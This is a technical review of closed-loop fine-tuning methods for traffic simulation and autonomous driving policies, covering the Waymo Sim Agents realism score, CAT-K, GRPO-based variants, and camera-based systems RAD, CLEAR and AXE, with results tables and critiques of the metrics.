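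The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public competition for traffic models that began in 2023. Entrants receive one second of each test scene and submit 32 rollouts of the next eight seconds. The ideal measure would be the probability that a model assigns to what really happened. The challenge approximates this probability one feature at a time instead of scoring the full future, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

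To score a cyclist's speed, for example, the evaluator sorts all the cyclist's speeds from the 32 rollouts into a histogram. If the recorded speed at some moment falls into a bin that holds 30% of the simulated values, that moment scores 0.30. The feature's score is the geometric mean of these numbers over road users and moments, and the realism score is a weighted sum of the feature scores. For yes-or-no features, the score is the share of rollouts that match the log. If a car had no collision in the log but collides in 4 of 32 rollouts, it scores 28/32, or about 0.88.

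Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights for the 2025 edition:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Collision | 0.25 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest object, time to collision | 0.10 each |
| Speed, acceleration, angular speed, angular acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Distance to the road edge, running a red light | 0.05 each |

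Half of the score thus depends on two kinds of accident, and only a fifth on how the road users move. The score measures statistical similarity, not closeness to the recorded path. The histogram pools each road user's values over the eight seconds, so braking too early or too late may lower the score only slightly if the overall mix of speeds is right. Pooling also prevents the recorded drives themselves from reaching 1, and they scored 0.722 in the edition that Peng and colleagues used.

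### Results before and after fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues trained models with 1 million and 10 million parameters. ADE here is the average over all 32 rollouts.

| Measure | 1M, pre-trained | 1M, reward only | 1M, fine-tuned | 10M, pre-trained | 10M, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.490 | 0.320 | 0.597 | 0.549 | 0.608 |
| Collision | 0.544 | 0.239 | 0.863 | 0.673 | 0.877 |
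| Leaving the road | 0.525 | 0.164 | 0.804 | 0.655 | 0.825 |
| Speed | 0.390 | 0.257 | 0.412 | 0.439 | 0.433 |
| Acceleration | 0.235 | 0.115 | 0.219 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| Angular speed | 0.504 | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.502 | 0.455 |
| Angular acceleration | 0.447 | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.454 | 0.423 |
| ADE (m) | 6.33 | 7.79 | 2.44 | 4.51 | 2.43 |
| minADE (m) | 3.18 | 6.92 | 1.87 | 2.27 | 1.71 |

Fine-tuning raised the small model's realism score from 0.490 to 0.597, higher than that of the pre-trained model ten times its size. A model trained with reward alone scored 0.320, barely better than the 0.287 for a rule that keeps every road user at a constant velocity. Each road user has 169 possible tokens at each step, so a model without pre-training seldom produces traffic good enough to learn from.

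The whole gain in "realism" came from fewer collisions and less driving off the road, so the higher score doesn't mean that the traffic moved more like people. This edition of the benchmark has nine features, and the average score on the other seven went from 0.473 before fine-tuning to 0.472 after it in the small model, and from 0.492 to 0.480 in the larger one. In the small model, the scores for acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration all fell, and both angular scores ended below those of the model trained on reward alone. In the larger model, all four movement scores fell.

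Peng and colleagues acknowledge that computing positions directly from accelerations can produce movements that no vehicle could make. But the pre-trained model has the same weakness, so that weakness can't explain the decline. The reward is a likelier cause because it measures position and ignores heading, so a car that wobbles along the recorded path loses almost no reward.

### How much the collision penalty contributed

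The team fine-tuned the small model with four values of λ.

| λ | Collision score | Realism score | ADE (m) | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.834 | 0.590 | 2.41 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 0.863 | 0.597 | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.595 | 2.84 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.594 | 3.06 | 2.02 |

With λ = 0 the reward has no collision term, yet the collision score still rose from 0.544 to 0.834, which is 91% of the improvement achieved with λ = 2. The score for leaving the road also rose, from 0.525 to 0.804, although no version of the reward has a term for the road edge. Cloning had left the model prone to covariate shift, and its road users drifted slowly off their paths, into one another and off the road. Training the model on its own rollouts, with the recorded position as the target, corrected most of this. Recorded drivers very rarely crash, so a model that stays near their recorded positions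 rarely crashes either.

Increasing the penalty λ raised ADE throughout. Beyond λ = 2 it also lowered the collision score, which at 10 was slightly worse than with no penalty. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because distance gives information at every step, while collisions are rare and noisy. Normalisation may add to the problem, since when collisions dominate the standard deviation of the returns, dividing by it shrinks the part that comes from distance. The team reports one figure per setting, with no spread between runs, so the ranking of the four values is much less certain than the jump from 0.544 to 0.834.

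### Did the traffic become less varied?

Before fine-tuning, the small model's average rollout was 3.2 m further from the log than its best one. Afterwards the gap was 0.6 m. Part of this change is clearly an improvement, because rollouts that had drifted off the road no longer inflate the average. But the rollouts had probably also become more alike. The best rollout had half the error of the average one before fine-tuning and 77% of it afterwards. If every error had shrunk by the same factor, this ratio would not have changed. In the larger model, it rose from 50% to 70%.

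There is reason to expect this, because the distance reward can favour traffic that always takes the most common path. Suppose that 60% of drivers at a junction go straight on, 40% turn left, and the two paths lie 20 m apart on average. Simulated traffic that copies these proportions takes a different path from the real driver 48% of the time, for an average error of 9.6 m. Traffic that always goes straight is wrong 40% of the time, for an average error of 8 m, so it earns a higher reward even though 40% of real drivers turn left. The objective has no entropy bonus or KL penalty to counteract this.

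The strongest model in the comparison, an imitation-trained entry called MVTE, seems to have kept much more variety in its rollouts. They were 3.86 m from the log on average, and the best was 1.67 m away, with a realism score of 0.645. Peng and colleagues didn't measure variety directly, so this is an inference from the distances. Variety matters for testing because if simulated drivers show only the most common behaviour at a junction, such as going straight, the planner isn't tested against a driver who turns.

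### A test with 64 planners

Peng and colleagues also asked whether the fine-tuned traffic is more useful for comparing planners. They built 64 simple planners. Each one tries between 9 and 81 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, looks 6 to 16 steps ahead and takes the first step of the best option. They ran all 64 in each kind of simulated traffic and compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from log replay.

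The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, rose from 0.859 to 0.865 with the small model and from 0.845 to 0.866 with the large one. The average error in the planners' estimated returns fell by about 4% with the small model, from 10.5 to 10.1. These gains are much smaller than the change in the realism score, and with 64 planners, the small model's 0.006 gain in rank correlation could easily be chance.

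Even these gains are hard to interpret because the team used log replay as the correct answer. They considered it the most neutral option because nobody knows how the planners would have done on real roads. But fine-tuning rewarded the simulated road users for staying near the log, so their traffic should resemble log replay more closely whether or not it reacts better to a planner. The four models also agreed with one another (0.91 to 0.96) more than any of them agreed with the replay.

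### CAT-K: closed-loop training without a reward

If most of the improvement comes from penalizing distance to the log, supervised learning might achieve it too. Earlier attempts had failed because when a simulated car goes straight on where the recorded car turned left, the recording no longer shows what it should do next. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) solved this with Closest Among Top-K (CAT-K), a method that keeps each rollout close to the recording.

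It starts from SMART, another token-based traffic model. SMART has a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each representing half a second of movement, and the team used a version with 7 million parameters. Fine-tuning comes after ordinary cloning.

1. Place all road users in their recorded starting positions.
2. For each one, list the K tokens that the policy considers most likely. The main experiment used K = 32.
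3. Among these, choose the token that brings the road user closest to its next recorded position, and move it there.
4. Label the situation with the correct answer, which is the token from the whole vocabulary that leads closest to the recorded position.
5. Repeat for every half-second of the eight seconds.
6. Train the policy to give the labelled tokens a high probability in the situations that it reached.

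This is close to DAgger, with the recording in place of the expert. The policy's own probabilities determine which small errors it learns to correct, while step 3 keeps the road user close enough to the recording for the recording to provide a correction. K sets the balance between the two. With K = 1 the road user always follows the policy's most probable token, and with K = 2,048 the procedure is ordinary behaviour cloning.

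The team compared ways of generating the practice situations on 880 validation scenes, under the rules of 2024.

| Fine-tuning method | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 |
| Small random disturbances of the recorded path | 0.7562 |
| Rollouts with the likeliest token | 0.6361 |
| Rollouts sampled from the five likeliest tokens | 0.6478 |
| CAT-K, K = 5 | 0.7423 |
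| CAT-K, K = 32 | 0.7616 |

Closed-loop practice was harmful on its own and helped only when the rollouts stayed near the log. With K = 5, they strayed too far. Random disturbances, which don't reflect the errors the policy makes, gave no benefit. CAT-K also avoids the earlier junction problem. It trains the policy to turn left in a scene where the driver turned left and to go straight in a scene where the driver went straight, so the policy never has to choose one path for both.

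On the public leaderboard, the small SMART model scored 0.7702 with CAT-K, compared with 0.7591 without it and 0.7614 for a version with 102 million parameters. CAT-K's closed-loop training accounts for only 0.0031 of the 0.0111 gain, because Zhang and colleagues' own cloned version of the small model, tuned with equal care, scored 0.7671.

The method also reduced the collision rate of a policy that drives a single car from 5.7% to 4.2%, and its off-road rate from 0.53% to 0.35%. Training on only the policy's most probable option cut collisions almost as much, to 4.3%, but raised the off-road rate to 1.4%. The collision figures are more reliable, because these off-road rates correspond to only about 3 to 12 events in 880 scenes.

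### Adding a reward to the token models

Several teams have since tried to improve on this with reinforcement fine-tuning. They were inspired by DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model, and its training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO generates several rollouts from the same starting point and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. This corrects the crude baseline in Peng and colleagues' method, because GRPO compares each attempt at a difficult merge only with other attempts at the same merge.

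R1Sim, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, uses 32 rollouts per scene and a KL penalty. Its reward at each step is

± exp(−α × distance to the recorded position),

with a minus sign if the road user is in a collision. One consequence is odd: a collision on the recorded path costs 1, while a collision far away from it costs almost nothing. Even so, multiplying the two parts worked better than adding them.

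R1Sim raised the realism score of a cloned SMART model from 0.7591 to 0.7675. It raised the score of a model that had already had CAT-K training only from 0.7687 to 0.7688, while the collision score rose from 0.9707 to 0.9713 and the score for leaving the road fell by 0.0001. Supervised CAT-K training had already achieved nearly all the realism gain available from fine-tuning with the reward.

Wang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning substantially reduced the entropy of the policy's token choices in both easy and hard scenes. They interpret this as reduced uncertainty, but it is equally consistent with a loss of variety. The drop in entropy is more direct evidence about variety than the gap between ADE and minADE.

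Pei and colleagues used the realism score itself as the reward. They trained their model, SMART-R1, with a round of CAT-K, then reinforcement fine-tuning, then more CAT-K to bring it back towards the logs. The advantage is the realism score minus 0.77, roughly what the model achieved before the reinforcement fine-tuning. In tests on 2% of the validation scenes, this fixed threshold raised the score from 0.7734 after one round of CAT-K to 0.7740, while PPO lowered it to 0.7611 and GRPO to 0.7701. A threshold of 0.76 or 0.78 removed the gain. So did a KL coefficient ten times larger than the chosen 0.04, which kept the policy too close to its reference policy, or ten times smaller, which let it drift too far.

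*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) also rewards realism directly rather than closeness to the recorded path, because once a simulated car is in a dangerous situation, swerving back to that path may not be the most realistic response. A set of 32 rollouts yields only one realism score, so the method recomputes the score with each rollout left out in turn. A rollout earns a positive reward if the score without it is lower than the average of these recomputed scores. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its imitation-trained starting point.

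### The best scores

Pei and colleagues' comparison from September 2025 gives these results under the 2025 rules.

| Model | Main feature | Realism score | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 | CAT-K, then reward, then CAT-K | 0.7858 | 1.29 |
| TrajTok | Motion tokens built partly from rules | 0.7852 | 1.32 |
| SMART with CAT-K | Supervised closed-loop training | 0.7846 | 1.31 |
| RLFTSim | Realism score as reward | 0.7844 | 1.35 |
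| SMART | Behaviour cloning | 0.7814 | 1.39 |

SMART-R1 ranked first when its developers submitted it. In May 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art realism for RLFTSim. In July, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) still described the top of the leaderboard as mainly closed-loop and token-based imitation models. The model in that paper, which has no closed-loop fine-tuning, scores 0.7145. It falls short mostly on collisions and leaving the road, the same two weaknesses Peng and colleagues' pre-trained models had.

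The top scores differ very little. SMART-R1, the leader, scores 0.0044 above plain SMART. CAT-K accounts for 0.0032 of that gap, and the reward stage adds at most 0.0012, about three fifths of which comes from the score for leaving the road. SMART-R1 was trained on the formula used to rank it, so its lead is weak evidence of more human-like traffic, although its minADE also improved. Changes to the scoring rules affect the results more than any of these methods, as the CAT-K entry rose from 0.7702 in 2024 to 0.7846 in 2025 with almost identical movement scores. These changes also mean that none of these numbers is comparable with Peng and colleagues' 0.608.

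So a reward is hardly necessary for a high realism score. It may still be necessary for safety, because a higher score can come with more collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared SMART with CAT-K, which had the highest realism score, 0.755, with a policy trained mainly by reward, which scored 0.725 but had a better collision rate. For this reason, *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations alongside the realism score, and leaves out vehicles that don't move.

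### RIFT and ForSim: counting collisions per kilometre

RIFT (2025) and its successor, *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), evaluate traffic policies by such event rates from the start. Both run in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns, and control the vehicles most likely to interact with the car under test. They begin with Pluto, a planner trained by imitation on real driving, which proposes many candidate paths and gives each a confidence score. Fine-tuning adjusts the scoring part and, in ForSim, also the part that predicts how other road users will move. Both systems simulate each candidate, compute its return and shift confidence towards those that beat the group's average.

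RIFT simulates each candidate plan without letting the surrounding traffic react, while ForSim replans at every simulated step and updates its predictions for that traffic. ForSim always continues with the new plan closest to the original, so that a cautious candidate does not turn into an aggressive one halfway. This resembles CAT-K, except that ForSim stays close to the policy's own proposal instead of a recorded path.

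Chen and colleagues tested the methods with three random seeds. The ± values show the spread.

| Method | Collisions per km | Route progress | Uncomfortable driving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto, imitation only | 5.06 ± 2.69 | 564 ± 114 | 56 ± 4 |
| Pluto with supervised fine-tuning | 6.33 ± 2.23 | 780 ± 41 | 68 ± 5 |
| Pluto with Peng and colleagues' method | 4.11 ± 3.90 | 819 ± 74 | 70 ± 4 |
| Pluto with RIFT | 6.83 ± 2.62 | 995 ± 85 | 77 ± 3 |
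| Pluto with ForSim | 3.95 ± 1.57 | 1005 ± 32 | 57 ± 3 |
| FREA, reward only | 30.42 ± 5.28 | 293 ± 69 | 72 ± 2 |

The spreads are too wide to rank the imitation-based methods by collisions. FREA is the only clear outlier, with 30 collisions per kilometre and the least progress. Its result supports the same conclusion as the result from Peng and colleagues' model without pre-training.

The results for progress and comfort are firmer. RIFT nearly doubled the distance covered but made harsh acceleration much more common, whereas ForSim covered the same distance while driving about as smoothly as the imitation policy. Chen and colleagues credit the smoothness to a steering controller and a simple physical model of the car, which ForSim uses to simulate each outcome. They didn't test CAT-K, so the experiment can't show whether supervised practice would have done as well here too.

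## Camera-based policies fine-tuned inside simulators: RAD, CLEAR and AXE

The policies in the Waymo experiments received lanes, vehicles and traffic lights as a processed list. A camera-based policy works from images, so closed-loop training needs a new image for every position the policy reaches, but a recording contains only images from the human driver's path.

Three systems fine-tune camera-based policies in simulators, and each limits policy drift differently. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt recorded streets as 3D scenes and kept training the policy to imitate human drivers during reward training. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a game-engine simulator and let the reward change only corrections to an existing plan. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used rebuilt streets, but froze the imitation-trained policy and trained a small add-on with a KL penalty.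 RAD cut collisions by more than half but accelerated more harshly. CLEAR doubled its score on long routes but became less comfortable on short ones. AXE describes its training in detail but reports no driving results.

### Rebuilding a street from a recording

3D Gaussian splatting represents a street as a very large number of small, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a colour, an opacity, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which sets its size, shape and orientation. Its density at a point x is

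exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

so it is densest at the centre and fades towards the edge. To draw an image, the renderer projects each blob onto the image plane, where it becomes a flat ellipse with a two-dimensional covariance, as *ParkingWorld* (2026) describes for a simulator of car parks. For each pixel, the renderer then combines the ellipses from front to back:

pixel colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

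Here c is an ellipse's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest ellipse has an opacity of 0.6 and the next has an opacity of 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour, which leaves 20% for whatever lies behind them.

This calculation is differentiable, so a program can fit the blobs to a recording. It repeatedly renders the views from the recording car's cameras, compares them with the real images, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. The renderer can then produce views from positions where the recording car never was. If the policy steers 40 cm to the left, its next image shows the street from 40 cm further left, and the policy has to respond to that.

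The blobs can also be edited, which *Reconstruction Matters* (2026) lists as an advantage of the method for driving simulation. A simulator can move a vehicle's blobs together, separately from the street. RAD uses log replay, so the traffic repeats its recorded movements and doesn't react to the policy, although the images change with the policy's actions.

Gao and colleagues chose the technique because earlier methods, which store the scene inside a neural network, render too slowly. They list its weak points as low light, views that no camera recorded, and pedestrians, whose bodies bend as they walk. The unrecorded views directly affect training. RAD ends an episode when the car collides, strays more than 2 m from the human path or points more than 40° away from it, because the images usually become noisy after that. The policy can therefore practise recovering only from small errors.

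### What rendering costs

Each rebuilt scene takes about 1.5 GB of storage, and NVIDIA's full public set takes about 1.5 TB, according to the company's guide to closed-loop training with its simulator AlpaSim. Computing time limits training more than storage does. AXE's training used about 940,000 driving decisions and took 34.5 hours on eight H100 processors, each of which ran seven copies of the renderer as well as the policy. That is about one decision per processor per second, including learning time.

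Simulators without images can run billions of steps. Da Col and colleagues add that training on many rendered frames risks overfitting the policy to the renderer. CLEAR uses CARLA, which renders images with a game engine instead of splatting. CLEAR collected 100 million samples in about six days, or 190 a second across 40 processors. The models and hardware differ too much for a precise comparison, but CLEAR trained on roughly a hundred times as much experience as AXE.

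### RAD's training stages and actions

RAD trains in three stages.

1. The network learns to find lanes, traffic signals and other road users in the camera images, using labels.
2. With that part frozen, an image encoder and a planning module learn by behaviour cloning from 2,000 hours of expert human driving.
3. The policy drives in rebuilt scenes and trains with PPO, alternating with further cloning updates on real recordings. The part from the first stage stays frozen.

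Like the Waymo team, Gao and colleagues chose difficult scenes for reward training, in this case dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They tested the policy on 337 held-out scenes of the same kind.

At each decision the policy picks how far to move over the next half-second. It has 61 sideways options, from 75 cm left to 75 cm right in steps of 2.5 cm, and 61 forward options, from 0 to 15 m in steps of 25 cm. It chooses the two separately:

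π(a | s) = π_lateral(a_x | s) × π_longitudinal(a_y | s).

The network therefore needs 122 outputs to cover 3,721 combinations. An earlier model from the same group, VADv2, chose among 4,096 complete three-second paths. According to the conference slides for *RAD*, this large set made it hard for reinforcement learning to explore and converge.

Choosing steering and speed separately is a problem when they depend on each other. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and a driver would steer around it at speed half the time and brake in a straight line the other half. A policy that matches these proportions but samples steering and speed independently will keep its speed and go straight toward the van a quarter of the time. The next decision may correct this, and a well-trained policy can avoid it by committing to one option, but the formula can't represent the driver's mix of the two.

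### Penalties and hints

The reward consists of four penalties: for hitting a moving road user, hitting a static obstacle, exceeding the 2 m limit and exceeding the 40° limit. A static collision occurs when the car's outline overlaps the blobs of an obstacle. The first penalty affects only the choice of speed and the other three affect only steering, so RAD learns from its reward to avoid moving vehicles by braking or accelerating, and parked ones by steering.

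As in BC-SAC, a stationary car that nobody hits receives the highest possible reward. There is no term for progress, comfort or traffic lights.

Penalties like these are rare, so Gao and colleagues added auxiliary objectives that indicate which way the policy should change its action. After a collision with something ahead, training shifts probability towards every option slower than the one the policy chose. After a collision with something on the left, it shifts probability towards every option further right. PPO alone would adjust only the action that the policy tried.

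PPO with these penalties reduced collisions only when the policy also received hints about which way to correct. A policy trained by imitation alone collided in 22.9% of scenes. The collision rate was 24.9% with PPO but no hints, 18.7% with hints but no PPO, and 8.9% with both.

One questionable hint encourages the policy to accelerate when another vehicle hits the car from behind. Replayed vehicles never brake for the car, so this may only teach the policy to keep out of their way. That could help in the test, which uses the same kind of traffic, without making the car safer on a real road.

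### Why the imitation updates continue

The four penalties don't account for smoothness, and they treat all paths within the 2 m and 40° limits alike. Gao and colleagues found that exploration could pull the policy away from human behaviour and make its actions less smooth, so they kept training it to imitate recorded drives throughout the reward stage. The recordings also contain real camera images, which may help keep the policy from overfitting to rendered ones, although the experiment doesn't test this.

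They compared five mixes of reward and imitation updates. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. The average distance is presumably in metres, like the 2 m limit.

| Reward : imitation | Collisions | Over 2 m off path | Over 40° off heading | Average distance from path | Forward jerk | Sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | 22.9% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.238 | 3.928 | 0.103 |
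| 1:0 | 14.3% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.345 | 4.204 | 0.085 |
| 2:1 | 13.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 0.274 | 4.538 | 0.092 |
| 4:1 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 0.257 | 4.495 | 0.082 |
| 8:1 | 12.5% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 0.323 | 5.285 | 0.115 |

The paper uses the 4:1 mix when it compares RAD with other systems. This version collided in about 30 of the 337 test scenes, 61% fewer than the 77 for imitation alone. Most of the reduction was in collisions with moving road users, where the rate fell from 21.1% to 8.0%.

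Human-likeness changed less, improving on some measures and worsening on others. The policy drove 8% further from the human path on average, with 14% more forward jerk but 20% less sideways jerk. Large departures in position became slightly more common, and large departures in heading slightly less common. Their combined rate fell from 6.6% to 6.3%, a difference of one scene.

Continued imitation clearly helped with the path. With reward updates alone, the average distance was 0.345. But imitation didn't prevent harsher acceleration and braking. All four policies with reward updates had more forward jerk than the imitation policy, and the one without imitation updates had the least of the four. The mixes are hard to rank by collisions because the gap between 4:1 and 8:1 is about 12 scenes, and the paper reports one figure for each mix, with no spread between training runs.

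### The threefold cut in collisions

The paper's main claim is that RAD's collision rate is three times lower than that of imitation-based methods. This compares RAD's 8.9% with 27.0% for VADv2, the best of three other systems. The imitation-only version of RAD has a collision rate 2.6 times that of the fine-tuned version.

The choice of comparison matters more for the other measures.

| Measure | VADv2 | RAD, imitation only | RAD, 4:1 |
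|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 27.0% | 22.9% | 8.9% |
| Large departures from path or heading | 24.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Average distance from path | 0.273 | 0.238 | 0.257 |
| Forward jerk | 7.782 | 3.928 | 4.495 |
| Sideways jerk | 0.171 | 0.103 | 0.082 |

RAD looks safer, smoother and closer to the human path than VADv2. But nearly all of the reduction in large departures from that path, and all of the reduction in average distance from it and in forward jerk, came before any reward training. Reward training then slightly increased the average distance and forward jerk.

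The measures also leave out timing. Average distance uses the nearest point on the human path, so a car that follows that path far too slowly still gets a perfect score. The average also excludes moments after a collision or a large departure. The nine reported measures don't include route progress, which fell to 88% with BC-SAC. RAD may have avoided some collisions by driving more slowly.

The reward experiments show a similar trade-off. Without the heading penalty, the policy collided in 16.6% of scenes, a quarter fewer than the imitation policy. It was also smoother, with a forward jerk of 3.334 and a sideways jerk of 0.067, and stayed almost as close to the human path, at an average distance of 0.243. The full reward reduced collisions to 8.9% but had the highest forward jerk of the six rewards tested. A developer who cares about passenger comfort might reasonably prefer to start from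 the version without the heading penalty.

### CLEAR: learning corrections to a plan

CLEAR starts with a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text as input and produces a driving plan. The model uses one front camera image and combines InternVL3-1B, a vision and language model with about a billion parameters, with the design of an earlier driving system called SimLingo. Shi and colleagues pre-trained it by imitation on 3.1 million samples of expert driving in CARLA. The expert is a program, so the pre-trained model resembles a competent simulated driver rather than recorded people.

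The pre-trained model outputs a path and a series of positions over time, which together give a route and a speed. CLEAR reads off the path's sideways offset ŷ at four fixed distances ahead, and the target speed v̂. A small network receives these five numbers along with the model's internal features, and outputs a probability distribution over five corrections:

(Δy₁, Δy₂, Δy₃, Δy₄, Δv) ~ π(· | features, ŷ₁, …, ŷ₄, v̂).

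The command that the car follows is the plan plus the correction:

yₖ = clip(ŷₖ + Δyₖ), for k = 1 to 4

v = clip(v̂ + Δv).

Clip moves any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. A conventional controller turns the result into steering, throttle and brake. This is called a residual policy because the policy uses reward to learn only the difference between the plan and the command. If the plan passes 30 cm too close to a parked car, the policy can learn to shift the plan 30 cm away from the car at the relevant distances and leave the rest unchanged.

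PPO trains the corrections, while the vision and language parts of the model stay frozen. At each step the reward is

progress along the route × product of soft penalties − hard penalty.

A soft penalty multiplies the reward for progress by a factor between 0 and 1, so progress made while driving badly earns less. Hard penalties for collisions and for violating red lights or stop signs end the episode. Unlike the rewards in BC-SAC and RAD, this reward directly encourages the policy to keep moving and obey signals.

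CARLA caused much of the engineering work because each copy of the simulator needs about 6 GB of graphics memory and often crashes. Shi and colleagues therefore ran 64 copies on 32 older V100 GPUs, connected over a network to eight H100s that ran the policy.

### CLEAR before and after

The main test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction.

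| Model | Training | Driving score | Success rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B (SimLingo) | Imitation | 13.1 | 0% | 19.6% |
| InternVL2-1B | Imitation, then reward | 37.4 | 25% | 41.9% |
| InternVL3-1B | Imitation | 18.4 | 0% | 21.2% |
| InternVL3-1B | Imitation, then reward | 39.9 | 25% | 47.2% |

Reward training more than doubled both models' driving scores, and each model went from no successful routes to nine. The scores rose mainly because the car got further along the route. With InternVL3-1B, the driving score was 87% of route completion before fine-tuning and 84% after. On average, the car still covered less than half of each route.

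Two further experiments on this test varied the policy's output and the amount of training. When the policy output steering and throttle directly, discarding the planned path, it scored 33.9 instead of 39.9. The amount of training mattered more. With 10 million samples and small batches, the score was 12.7, below the model's 18.4 before any reward training. It rose to 25.3 with 40 million samples and 39.9 with 100 million. Batch size grew with the number of samples, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it does show that too little reinforcement fine-tuning can leave a policy worse than it started.

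On Bench2Drive, a test of 220 short routes, each about 150 m long, the imitation-trained model was already strong. The closest comparison is between SimLingo and the version of CLEAR that uses the same vision and language model.

| Measure | SimLingo | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Success rate | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Efficiency | 259.2 | 268.2 |
| Comfort | 33.7 | 31.1 |
| Merging | 54.0% | 56.8% |
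| Overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
| Traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |

CLEAR's success rate rose by the equivalent of two routes, but its scores for particular skills changed much more. It became better at overtaking and giving way, and worse at emergency braking and traffic signs. The scores for giving way are probably based on only about ten routes, since most models in the comparison score an exact multiple of 10%. The fall in the traffic-sign score is hard to explain, because running a red light or a stop sign ends a training episode with a penalty. Shi and colleagues emphasise the average of the five skills, which rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, and don't discuss this fall.

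Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, so both systems drive much faster than the vehicles around them. Fine-tuning increased this difference and reduced comfort. The version with InternVL3-1B had the highest overall score but an even lower comfort score, 25.7.

The paper compares CLEAR with human driving only once, on nuScenes, a set of real recordings. CLEAR's planned positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.49 m from the human's, closer than those of eight other systems, although CLEAR had never trained on real images. But this is an open-loop test, and the paper gives no result for the model before reward training, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning moved the plans closer to human driving or further from it.

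### AlpaSim and its scoring

AXE is an entry in NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition for camera-based policies. AlpaSim is NVIDIA's simulator for scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. It runs as separate services, so developers can spread the work over many processors. The organisers test entries on private scenes from nine countries.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, a different team's entry, set out the scoring for the track that AXE also entered. The policy makes ten decisions a second among replayed traffic. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or gets 4 m or more outside the route corridor. Otherwise its score is

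min(p / 0.8, 1),

where p is the distance covered as a share of the human's. A car that covers 60% of that distance scores 0.75, and one that covers 80% gets full marks. The score ignores comfort and traffic lights. A final ranking formula then combines results across scenes to estimate each policy's ability.

Such scores also depend on details of the simulator. In October 2026 the organisers corrected an error that had counted some drives as leaving the corridor when they hadn't, and rescored every entry. *Lao Siji* describes another case. AlpaSim's controller tracks the planned positions with no penalty for steering, so when a plan required stronger braking than the car could deliver, the controller steered instead and spun the car. This happened in 32 of 433 development scenes.

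### AXE: a frozen policy with small adapters

AXE's policy chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 paths, each four seconds long. Lim and colleagues built the list by grouping similar paths from recorded drives and their mirror images. A network scores every path for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and resembling human driving. A filter lowers the ranking of paths that appear to leave the road, or to hit a detected object within one second. The network then scores the best 256 again and selects one. In this final score, resemblance to human driving has a weight of only 0.02.

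Imitation training produced a policy with 48.3 million parameters, all of which stay frozen during reward training. The team added low-rank adapters to the part that scores the paths. If a layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapter changes this to

W + BA,

where training adjusts only the narrow matrices B and A. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries. With an inner width of 8, B and A have 4,096 between them. AXE's adapters have 0.54 million parameters, about 1% of the frozen policy. A separate critic has another 1.78 million.

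PPO trains the adapters with the reward

r = route completion × alignment − corridor penalty − violation.

The first three quantities lie between 0 and 1. Alignment measures how well the car keeps to the route laterally, and the corridor penalty applies when the car is between 1 m and 4 m from the route. The violation term is 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or crosses a boundary, any of which ends the episode. The reward closely follows the competition's scoring, with the same 4 m limit and the same omissions.

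During training, the policy decides twice a second instead of ten times. This reduces rendering and leaves fewer decisions between a mistake and its consequences. Lim and colleagues adjusted the discount to match, so a penalty three seconds ahead keeps 74% of its weight, compared with 2% in BC-SAC. The policy learns to follow each path for half a second, but in the competition it can choose a new one every tenth of a second. If it switches often between similar paths, it could drive less steadily than in training.

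Training first covered 2,202 scenes, then continued on the 894 in which the policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Scenes where the outcome never varies offer little to learn from, because no attempt is better than another. The number 2,202 matches the combined size of the reported training and validation sets, so the validation scenes probably can't serve as an independent test of the final policy.

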